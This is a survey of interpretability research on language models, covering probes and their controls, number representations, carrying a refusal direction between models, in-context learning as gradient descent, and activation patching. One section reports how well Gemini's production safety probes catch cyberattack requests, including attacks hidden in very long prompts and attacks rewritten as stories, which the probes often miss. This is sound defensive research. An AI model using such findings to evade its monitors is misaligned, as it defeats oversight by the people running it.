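The simplest remedy is to judge the probe only on held-out data. A probe that has memorised 1,000 random labels will get about half of the new ones right, whatever the width. Regularisation also helps. With more dimensions than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and a ridge penalty favours small weights. If the researcher chooses the penalty on held-out data, random targets tend to produce a large penalty and weights near zero.

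Neither remedy detects a shortcut that also works on the held-out data. A probe for parts of speech can memorise that "dog" is a noun and then label it correctly when it appears again in the test set. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word the same random label everywhere it appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

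*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that choosing probes for selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and that a more complex probe gives a better estimate of what the activations contain. This is right if the aim is to measure how much information is present. But almost anything computable from the prompt is present in some form. A model's next layer starts by applying linear maps to the residual stream, and someone studying the mechanism usually wants to know what information those maps can extract.

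The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success on a question. A probe could score well by detecting only how far along the reasoning a state came from. The control therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made the individual labels random. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

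### Numbers in language models

Controls protect against finding information that isn't there, but probes can also miss information that is there, as happened in research on how language models represent numbers. Researchers designed earlier probes on the assumption that a number's value, or its logarithm, lies along a straight line in activation space. The probes' outputs correlated with the true values but rarely gave the exact number, which suggested that the models represent numbers imprecisely.

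Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested this on models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model has a single token, and so a single input embedding, for every integer from 0 to 999. They compared a linear probe and a logarithmic one with two probes that give each integer k a score and pick the highest:

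score_k = (W_out s_k)·(W_in x),

where x is the embedding, W_in and W_out are matrices that the probe learns, and s_k is a fixed description of k. In one version, s_k was the number written in binary. In the other, it was a list of sines and cosines that vary with k at different frequencies.

A wave with a period of 10 takes the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it identifies the last digit but not the number's size. Waves with longer periods provide the remaining information. A weighted sum of a few waves can only approximate a straight line, and the error must be small for the result to round to the right integer out of 1,000. Comparing an embedding with the pattern expected for each integer can identify the exact number.

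In nearly every model, the sinusoidal probe almost perfectly recovered numbers that were absent from its training set. This matters because the embeddings have more dimensions than the training set had numbers (at most 950). Accuracy fell to zero when Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors.

The sinusoidal probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B. Yet that model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must represent numbers well in some other form. The outcome depended on the assumed shape of the representation, not on the model's size. A finding from a small model also helped researchers choose this better probe for large ones. Kadlčík and colleagues cite earlier work in which a transformer trained from scratch on modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, had learned similar waves.

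Unlike input embeddings, activations in later layers depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) fitted probes at every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. The sinusoidal probes exceeded 80% accuracy in almost every case, with most of the weaker results in the first and last layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, they also fitted probes on synthetic arithmetic prompts. These worked on other arithmetic prompts but failed on ordinary sentences, while probes fitted on ordinary sentences worked on both.

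*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found a similar gap with linear probes for a number's logarithm. On Mistral-7B, the R² was above 0.998 for synthetic prompts but 0.51 for scientific papers. Even within the synthetic data, a probe fitted on plain decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted on scientific notation scored 0.34 on plain decimals. A probe that succeeds on synthetic data, including a regression model's, may therefore rely on the prompt format.

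### Carrying directions between models

Data also mattered more than size when Armstrong and colleagues transferred three tools between their 110 pairs of language models. The tools were the refusal direction, a direction that picks out correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and a probe for whether a review is positive. The researchers' map is a ridge regression that predicts the second model's activations from the first's on the same unlabelled prompts. Applying it to a direction in the first model gives the matching direction in the second.

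Recovery is the effect of the direction carried over from the first model, as a share of the effect of the second model's own direction. A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% of the refusal effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while a map fitted only on school maths problems recovered 2%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. When the fitting data included the extra requests, a direction carried from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion recovered 101% of the effect, and one carried from the larger model to the smaller recovered 96%.

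The ridge formula explains why the prompts matter so much. Let X hold the first model's activations on the prompts used to fit the map, after subtracting their average. If the two models' activations correspond linearly, then carrying a direction d through the map amounts to replacing it with dS, where

S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX,

and then applying the true correspondence. Along a principal direction in which the activations have a sum of squares s, S keeps a fraction s/(s + λ). It keeps 90% where s = 9λ and nothing where the activations never vary. Armstrong and colleagues call ‖dS‖/‖d‖ the coverage of the direction. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%.

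Prompts on the right topic do not ensure coverage. The 5,400 questions included 600 science questions from ARC, but the map recovered only 16% of the accuracy gain on ARC. The correctness direction operates on activations from a question followed by a candidate answer, but the mapping prompts contained only questions. Coverage also could not predict which model pairs would do better with the same map, because that depends on how closely the two models correspond.

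These results are good evidence that language models of very different sizes share some linear structure. Transferring the refusal direction is of little practical use, since building one directly in the second model from the same 32 requests recovered 97%. Transferring the correctness direction and the review probe was more useful, because the second model would otherwise have needed labels.

### Decodable and used information

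A model may contain information that has no effect on its output. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. Linear probes on the models' activations identified the larger number with 94% to 99% accuracy, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Part of the gap came from how the models responded to the prompt. Two of them almost always chose the second number, and fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy to 92%. Even so, the original models did not use information that linear probes could read from their activations.

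Probes can point in the wrong direction even when their predictions are perfect. Suppose two activations, a and b, both equal the quantity z, but the model's output depends only on a. A ridge probe minimises the average of (w₁a + w₂b − z)² plus a penalty on w₁² + w₂². Since a and b are identical, the penalty for any given prediction is smallest when the weights are equal. The probe will therefore point halfway between the direction the model uses and one it ignores, and more data from the same source will not correct it.

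Something similar happened in Hagiwara's masked transformer, where the correct answer is known. A fit to its most important value had an R² of 0.998 and included the term ȳ/V with a weight of 0.72. The least-squares formula contains no such term. Other values in the last layer contributed ȳ/V with a weight of −0.72, so it cancelled out of the final prediction. Probing only the most important value would have found a quantity that the output did not depend on.

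Finding out which information a model uses requires changing its activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied a finer version of this test to a probe for true and false statements on Gemma 2 9B. It split the probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1%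 for random features.

The gap between what linear methods can read and what affects a model's output varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that linear methods could read a word's broader category in all of them. Changing the corresponding directions also had a substantial effect on the predicted words in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but often had little effect in Qwen3 14B.

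### Probes on production models

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model does not use the direction that the probe reads, because a monitor only needs to detect something. Probes also add little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Google DeepMind has put probes into production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed this work.

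They fitted most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds, including attacks hidden in prompts of around a million tokens. A standard linear probe, which averages the score w·h over all tokens, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones. It failed because averaging lowers the score of a short request in a long prompt. If each token of a 100-token request scores 10 and all other tokens score 0, the average is 10 when the request stands alone but 0.001 in a prompt of a million tokens.

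Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. One 2025 design takes the maximum of a running average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments uses a small neural network to weight each token, then takes the maximum over ten-token windows. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote as stories.

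| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe solved most of the problem with length without training on long prompts, which would have cost 22 times as much. It was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its overall error was somewhat higher. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either one alone, though the error bars were wide. The new design helped much less with the rewritten attacks, and the chosen probe still missed more than two in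 five of them.

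## The gradient-descent account of in-context learning

The gradient-descent account of in-context learning is a finding rather than an interpretability method, and is probably the best-known finding from regression transformers. According to this account, a transformer that reads examples in a prompt fits a small internal model to them by gradient descent, with each layer taking about one step while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. The evidence is strong for single attention layers trained on regression. For language models trained on text, the strongest version has failed, and weaker versions remain largely untested.

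### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a linear model predicts w·x, and its loss on N examples is (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)². One step of gradient descent from w = 0 gives w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new input is then

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_query).

Attention also adds up values weighted by similarities. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) chose weights that make the two computations identical. They used linear attention, which omits softmax, the function that makes attention weights sum to one. Each example is one token, (x_i, y_i), and the query token is (x_query, 0). The layer then works as follows:

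1. The key and query matrices keep x and delete y, so the similarity between example i and the query is x_i·x_query.
2. The value matrix deletes x and reverses the sign of y, which gives (0, −y_i).
3. The output matrix multiplies the weighted sum by η/N, and the layer adds the result to the query token. Its empty slot now holds −(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_query).
4. The model's final output reverses the sign again, which gives the gradient-descent prediction.

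The two sign changes allow the layers to be stacked. The same layer also changes each example's y_i to y_i − w·x_i, the part that the first step left unexplained. The next layer can then use these remainders to take a second step.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression, with ten examples per prompt and ten numbers per input. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. The trained weights also matched weights constructed to perform the gradient step. After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, averaging the two sets did not change the loss. This is much better evidence of a mechanism than similar outputs would be.

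### A single step compared with least squares

One gradient step is a poor way to do regression. With a single input variable x and the rule y = 2x, one step from zero gives a slope of 2ηm, where η is the learning rate and m is the average of x² over the examples in the prompt. This slope is correct only if η = 1/m. Least squares divides by m for each prompt, but the trained layer uses the same η for all of them, so its slope is wrong whenever a prompt's m differs from 1/η.

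For N examples with D-dimensional standard normal inputs, the best fixed learning rate is N/(N + D + 1). This follows from a result in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023). With two examples and one dimension, the rate is 0.5, and the slope after k steps is 2(1 − (1 − 0.5m)^k).

| Examples | Least squares | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
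|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), (1, 2) | 2 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 2.03 |
| (1, 2), (3, 6) | 2 | 5.00 | −2.50 | 8.75 |

Hagiwara points out that gradient descent replaces the division in least squares with repeated multiplication and addition. In the first two rows, the estimate gradually approaches the least-squares solution. In the last row, the inputs are too large for the learning rate, and each step makes the estimate worse.

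A single gradient-descent step at the best fixed learning rate leaves an average of (D + 1)/(N + D + 1) of the squared error from always guessing zero. With D = 20 dimensions and N = 40 examples, that is 0.34. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained had an error of 0.0006 in that setting, so it must have done much more than take one such step.

### Why one linear layer learns this step

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that a single linear attention layer cannot do better than one step of gradient descent on noisy regression when the inputs and hidden weight vectors are standard normal.

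The layer's prediction is linear in x_query, so the layer in effect applies some weight vector v to x_query. The proof first shows that minimising the loss means bringing v as close as possible, on average, to the ridge regression solution. The layer can build v only from sums of products of the entries in each example: x with x, x with y, and y with y. Reversing the sign of every y reverses the ridge solution but leaves the x-with-x and y-with-y sums unchanged. Those sums can therefore only add error, so the best v has the form B Σ y_i x_i for some fixed matrix B.

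Symmetry also determines B. The inputs and hidden vectors are distributed the same way in every direction, so rotating B does not change the loss. The loss is convex in B, so averaging B over all rotations cannot increase the loss. That average is a multiple of the identity matrix, so v is a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, which is what one gradient step produces.

The result depends heavily on the architecture. Mahankali and colleagues showed that the best single linear transformer layer takes one step of gradient descent on linear regression, even if a random neural network generates the outputs. Ahn and colleagues proved that when the inputs vary more in some directions than others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which rescales each direction to compensate. Their results for deeper linear transformers are weaker, and mostly show that weights implementing several preconditioned steps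 are a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero, which need not be the minimum.

### Deeper regression transformers

Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers with several linear attention layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant they called GD++ matched the transformers much better. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input x_j with (I − γXᵀX)x_j. This shrinks the inputs along the directions where they are largest, which makes the next gradient step more effective. For a five-layer model, they had to tune a learning rate and a γ for every layer. They also could no longer average the trained and constructed weights without raising the loss, so the evidence that this model implements GD++ comes mainly from its outputs.

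Standard transformers differ from this setup in two further ways. They use softmax attention, and one softmax head could not match a gradient step, though two can come close. When the similarities s_i are small, softmax gives each of the N examples a weight of roughly (1 + s_i)/N, and subtracting one head from another removes the constant 1/N. Standard transformers also usually receive x and y as separate tokens. A two-layer model trained this way apparently used its first layer to copy each y next to its x, which left only one layer for gradient descent. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, and training took about ten times as long.

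In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that deeper transformers use a different kind of algorithm. They trained a 12-layer model with softmax attention on the task from Garg and colleagues. They then fitted a new output layer to the activations after each layer and compared the resulting predictions with successive steps of known algorithms.

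The closest match was iterative Newton, a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss. It estimates the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating M ← 2M − MSM. In one dimension, each step squares the remaining error, 1 − SM, so an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. A gradient step instead multiplies the error by a fixed factor. If that factor is one half, 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.06.

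From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. The transformer also handled inputs that varied 100 times more in some directions than in others. On these inputs, Newton's method needed 21 steps to match the transformer, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 to converge.

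This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but it does not identify the algorithm. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform one Newton step per layer, whereas each layer of their trained model covered three. BFGS, which also uses curvature, fitted well too, and they claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent converged as fast as Newton's method, so the disagreement is partly about which methods count as gradient descent.

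Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) later questioned whether these models learn regression at all. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, they trained more than 30 small transformers on functions of the form ax + b. When a, b and x lay between −5 and 5, the largest possible output in training was 30. A 12-layer model given examples of 9x predicted well until the answer reached about 30, then kept predicting roughly 30. Gradient descent from zero, least squares and Newton's method would not do this, because with any of them, multiplying every y in the prompt by ten multiplies the prediction by ten.

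Naim and colleagues concluded that their models do not perform linear regression. That is right for large values, but the cap on the models' outputs is weaker evidence about how they work within the training range. GPT-2, for example, rescales its residual stream just before the output layer, which limits the size of the output whatever the earlier layers compute.

### Two hypotheses about language models

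Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, while expecting their results to explain only part of the process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separated two hypotheses that earlier work had tended to blur:

- **Existence:** for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent.
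- **Pretraining:** for any weights that result from pretraining and any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.

Explicit constructions prove the existence hypothesis for regression. Von Oswald and colleagues also showed that training on regression can find such weights, but this leaves the pretraining hypothesis open. A regression transformer is trained only on example pairs followed by a query, so it is trained directly to learn from examples, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text and acquires that ability as a by-product. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the regression setup deliberately removes the meaning of language.

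The pretraining hypothesis is also so broad that a single exception would refute it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a restricted version might be more reasonable, but say the right restrictions are unclear.

### Sparse weights and the order of examples

Shen and colleagues object that the constructed weights are much sparser than LLaMA-7B's. LLaMA-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. If x and y each had that many, the key and query matrices would be 8,192 by 8,192 with 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of the entries would be zero. Shen and colleagues counted the near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B and found far fewer.

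This objection is weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and dense matrices can have a sparse product. The product need not look sparse either, since nothing in language-model training forces x and y onto separate coordinates. For example, the matrix that keeps the first of two coordinates and zeroes the second has three zeros out of four entries, but after a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the same operation has 0.5 in every entry.

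Shen and colleagues also ask how a model could set the factor η/N when the number of examples varies. Softmax largely removes this difficulty because its weights sum to one, so it already averages over the examples.

Their argument from the order of examples is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the gradients from all the examples, so their order makes no difference. If in-context learning were equivalent to this, reordering the examples in a prompt would not change the output. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, in ten different orders, and the output probabilities varied substantially. This rules out exact equivalence with whole-batch gradient descent, both on the model's own weights and on an internal linear model.

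Gradient descent can depend on the order of the examples if it takes them one at a time. For example, if w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, training on (1, 2) and then (1, 0) gives w = 0.5, while the reverse order gives w = 1. Shen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, a popular variant. Both depended on the order, but much less than in-context learning did.

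Regression transformers can also be sensitive to the order of their examples, so order sensitivity does not clearly separate them from language models. When Naim and colleagues tested a 12-layer regression model on functions with coefficients about ten times larger than in training, sorting the examples by x reduced its error from 73.9 to 58.6. Order can affect a transformer for reasons unrelated to its learning algorithm, since each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A model whose output depends on order could therefore still contain a gradient-like computation.

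### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues next compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B. They either put one, two, four or eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 passes and then tested it without examples in the prompt. On four text classification datasets, they measured accuracy, the overlap between the two methods' ten most probable next tokens, and how closely the probabilities of the shared tokens agreed.

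In-context learning and fine-tuning gave clearly different results on all three measures. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the outputs less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on AGNews rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512, a level Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with only a few examples.

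These results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting a model is equivalent to fine-tuning it, but weaker evidence against the idea that gradient descent happens on a small internal model. The construction takes one gradient step per layer on a squared error, while the experiment trained the network itself on token probabilities until it converged. Shen and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or one late layer, and again found a mismatch. But they were guessing where an internal model might be, and searching every subset of the weights was infeasible.

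### Gradient descent one layer at a time

In 2023, Dai and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning does. Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found a flaw in one of the measures. It normalised the activations before subtracting them, so even two unrelated random changes could have a similarity of 0.25.

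They corrected the measure and added untrained models as a baseline, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps on networks with random weights. Across five datasets, the changes in attention output had an average similarity of 0.09 for both the trained model and an untrained one, which cannot learn in context. For changes in attention patterns, the trained model scored somewhat higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.15 for the untrained one.

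Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural mismatch between in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning the update to a layer also depends on gradients from later layers. They therefore tested layer-causal gradient descent, which converts each layer's output into a next-token prediction and uses the error to update only that layer. The method also processes tokens one at a time, so its result can depend on the order of the examples.

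Across six datasets, the new method raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and that of attention patterns from 0.27 to 0.34. These increases give some support to a layer-by-layer account, but the similarities are still low. The new method also produced larger gradients, and the researchers could not rule out that this caused the improvement.

### What survives for pretrained models

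The evidence contradicts the universal pretraining hypothesis but not the existence hypothesis. It is also still possible that, more narrowly, some parts of a language model take gradient-like steps on internal features when a task requires them. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how this could work for nonlinear tasks, with an MLP computing features of x and attention then fitting a linear model to them. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Deutch and colleagues searched a language model for the matrix products that would carry out those steps.

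The text datasets are also a poor test of the gradient-descent account. A language model has already learned about news topics in training, so the examples may mainly indicate which task to perform. The regression transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on a short list of hidden vectors behaved similarly, using the examples to infer which vector on the list applied. A new regression problem is a better test because the model has to infer the rule from the prompt.

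Pretrained models can solve such problems, as Vacareanu and colleagues showed, but their accuracy alone does not reveal which algorithm they use. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) describe a more direct test, in which they compared TinyLlama-1.1B's squared error on synthetic linear regression tasks with the errors of one gradient step and GD++. The paper reports no results for this test, only for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on a classification task, so it cannot settle the question.

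Individual predictions would be more informative than an average error. For the prompt with (1, 2) and (3, 6), least squares predicts 2 at x = 1, while one gradient-descent step with a learning rate of 0.5 predicts 5. But a language model has to read the numbers as text. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a study of cyclone forecasting, notes that neither number tokens nor the usual training loss directly encodes how far apart two numbers are. A wrong answer could therefore come from how the model reads or writes numbers, whatever algorithm it uses in between.

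## Activation patching and circuit analysis

Activation patching tests which parts of a model produce its answer. Probes can show that activations contain some quantity, and matching outputs can suggest an algorithm, but neither identifies those parts. To patch an activation, researchers replace it with one from another input and measure how the output changes. Repeating this for many components yields a candidate circuit. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that together carry out one computation.

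### Patching an additive regression model

Suppose a regression model has two components and outputs their sum:

A = 3x₁, B = 2x₂, output = A + B.

Patching takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean input, here x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. A writes 6, B writes 2, and the output is 8.
2. Run it on an altered input, here x₁ = x₂ = 0, and record the activations. Both are 0.
3. Run the clean input again, but replace A's activation with the 0 from the altered run.
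4. Compare the results using a metric. Here the metric is the output itself, which falls from 8 to 2.

A's effect is therefore 6, and B's, calculated the same way, is 2. Replacing A changes the output by the difference between A's clean and altered values, regardless of B's value. Patching one component at a time gives each component's exact contribution, and these contributions add up to the difference between the two runs.

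### A backup component

Now add a component C, which reads x₁ and A's output and makes up 90% of any shortfall:

C = 0.9 × max(0, 3x₁ − A).

On the clean input nothing is missing, so C writes 0 and the output is still 8. But when the researcher replaces A's activation with 0, C writes 5.4 and the output falls only to 7.4.

| Activations replaced | Effect without C | Effect with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 |
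| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | – | 0 |
| A and C | – | 6 |

Patching one component at a time now makes it seem that B matters most and that A and C barely matter. But patching in the other direction, by restoring A's clean value of 6 in the altered run, raises the output from 0 to 6, because C has no shortfall to make up. In both directions, C's role shows up only if the researcher also changes A.

### Metrics and altered prompts in language models

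Much patching research uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Earlier work had mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) used the task to test how much patching results depend on the researcher's choices.

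A language model outputs a probability for every token, so researchers must choose a metric for the effect of a patch. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the original answer with the logit difference, which is that answer's logit minus the other name's. Two heads in the circuit push GPT-2 towards the wrong name. In the altered runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring one head lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass the detection threshold. Logit difference has no lower limit, and Zhang and Nanda detected both heads with it.

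Results also depend on how the prompt is altered. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of key tokens instead of swapping in other words. When Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peak effects in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swaps did. This may be partly because noise pushes activations outside their normal range. The circuit's "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output, normally give 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they attended to the other name in the same way, but noise split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap, but only 49% with noise.

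Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps and logit differences, though they do not conclude that results from noise are wrong. They also missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique when they changed the first two names. Different changes trace different information, much as changing the hidden vector t in a regression task tests something different from changing the inputs.

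### Self-repair

Language models contain backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables units during training, so it might have encouraged backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, excluding its influence on later components. Self-repair is the change in the logit after replacing the head's output, minus the change in the head's direct effect. For component A above, this is −0.6 − (−6) = 5.4, the amount C added.

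In Pythia-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, replacing one attention head at a time across a million tokens of text changed the logit much less than the direct effect implied for many heads. Models of other sizes and families behaved similarly. The rest of the model usually compensated for only part of the loss, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so that replacing a helpful head improved the prediction.

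Possibly 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation alone. This step divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If replacing a head in the last layer changes the scale to S′, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. Layer normalisation divides the remaining contributions by a smaller scale, and the resulting 2% increase offsets more than half of the loss. A small regression transformer with layer normalisation could also show this effect, so experimenters can test for it without a large model.

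### Computations shared between components

In the additive model, the effect of patching two components together equals the sum of the effects of patching each separately. Zhang and Nanda found that this does not hold for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Restoring windows of three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the single-layer effects. Either the layers do something together that none does alone, or the joint patch blocks altered information that would otherwise pass between them.

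*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) repeated the analysis of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Restoring a single name mover head recovered 102% of the logit difference, and 96% when the prompts were reworded. Recovery can exceed 100% because other heads reduce the logit difference. However, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly after the removal of 15 features that responded strongly to particular names. Those features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the model had plenty of other information to use.

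A single attention head can also perform several functions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split heads and MLP layers into orthogonal directions and found overlapping functions within the name mover heads. Patching a whole head changes all of these functions at once.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers can patch one direction in a component's activations and leave the rest alone. This is more precise, but it can create an effect that the model does not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem on a linear network with three hidden units:

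h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₂ is always zero and the output doesn't depend on h₁. If a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the difference in h₁ spreads equally over both units, and the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃.

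Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that controlled which name the model treated as coming first. Patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer's activations cannot affect its output. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the patch reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. When they ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

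The toy network is not enough to settle every such case. Rotating its hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of h₃, so which direction counts as genuine depends on the choice of axes. In GPT-2, the argument for an illusion depends partly on evidence that the MLP layer contributes little to the circuit.

### From modular addition to Chinchilla

Circuit analysis has been most complete on small models with exact tasks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. The model represents each number a by waves cos(wa) and sin(wa) at a few frequencies w, all of them multiples of 2π/113. It then combines the waves using identities such as

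cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the model scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. Every term equals 1 when c is the correct sum, while for other answers the terms partly cancel. This model chooses among 113 answers, so it is a classifier rather than a regression model, but it offers the same kind of control because a researcher can test an explanation on all 12,769 possible inputs.

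In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, to study how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, compared with 26% for a 7-billion-parameter version, so they could not have studied this ability in the smaller model.

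For a fixed normalisation scale, the logits are a sum of contributions from every component, so the researchers could calculate all the direct effects from one run per prompt. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, but 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance.

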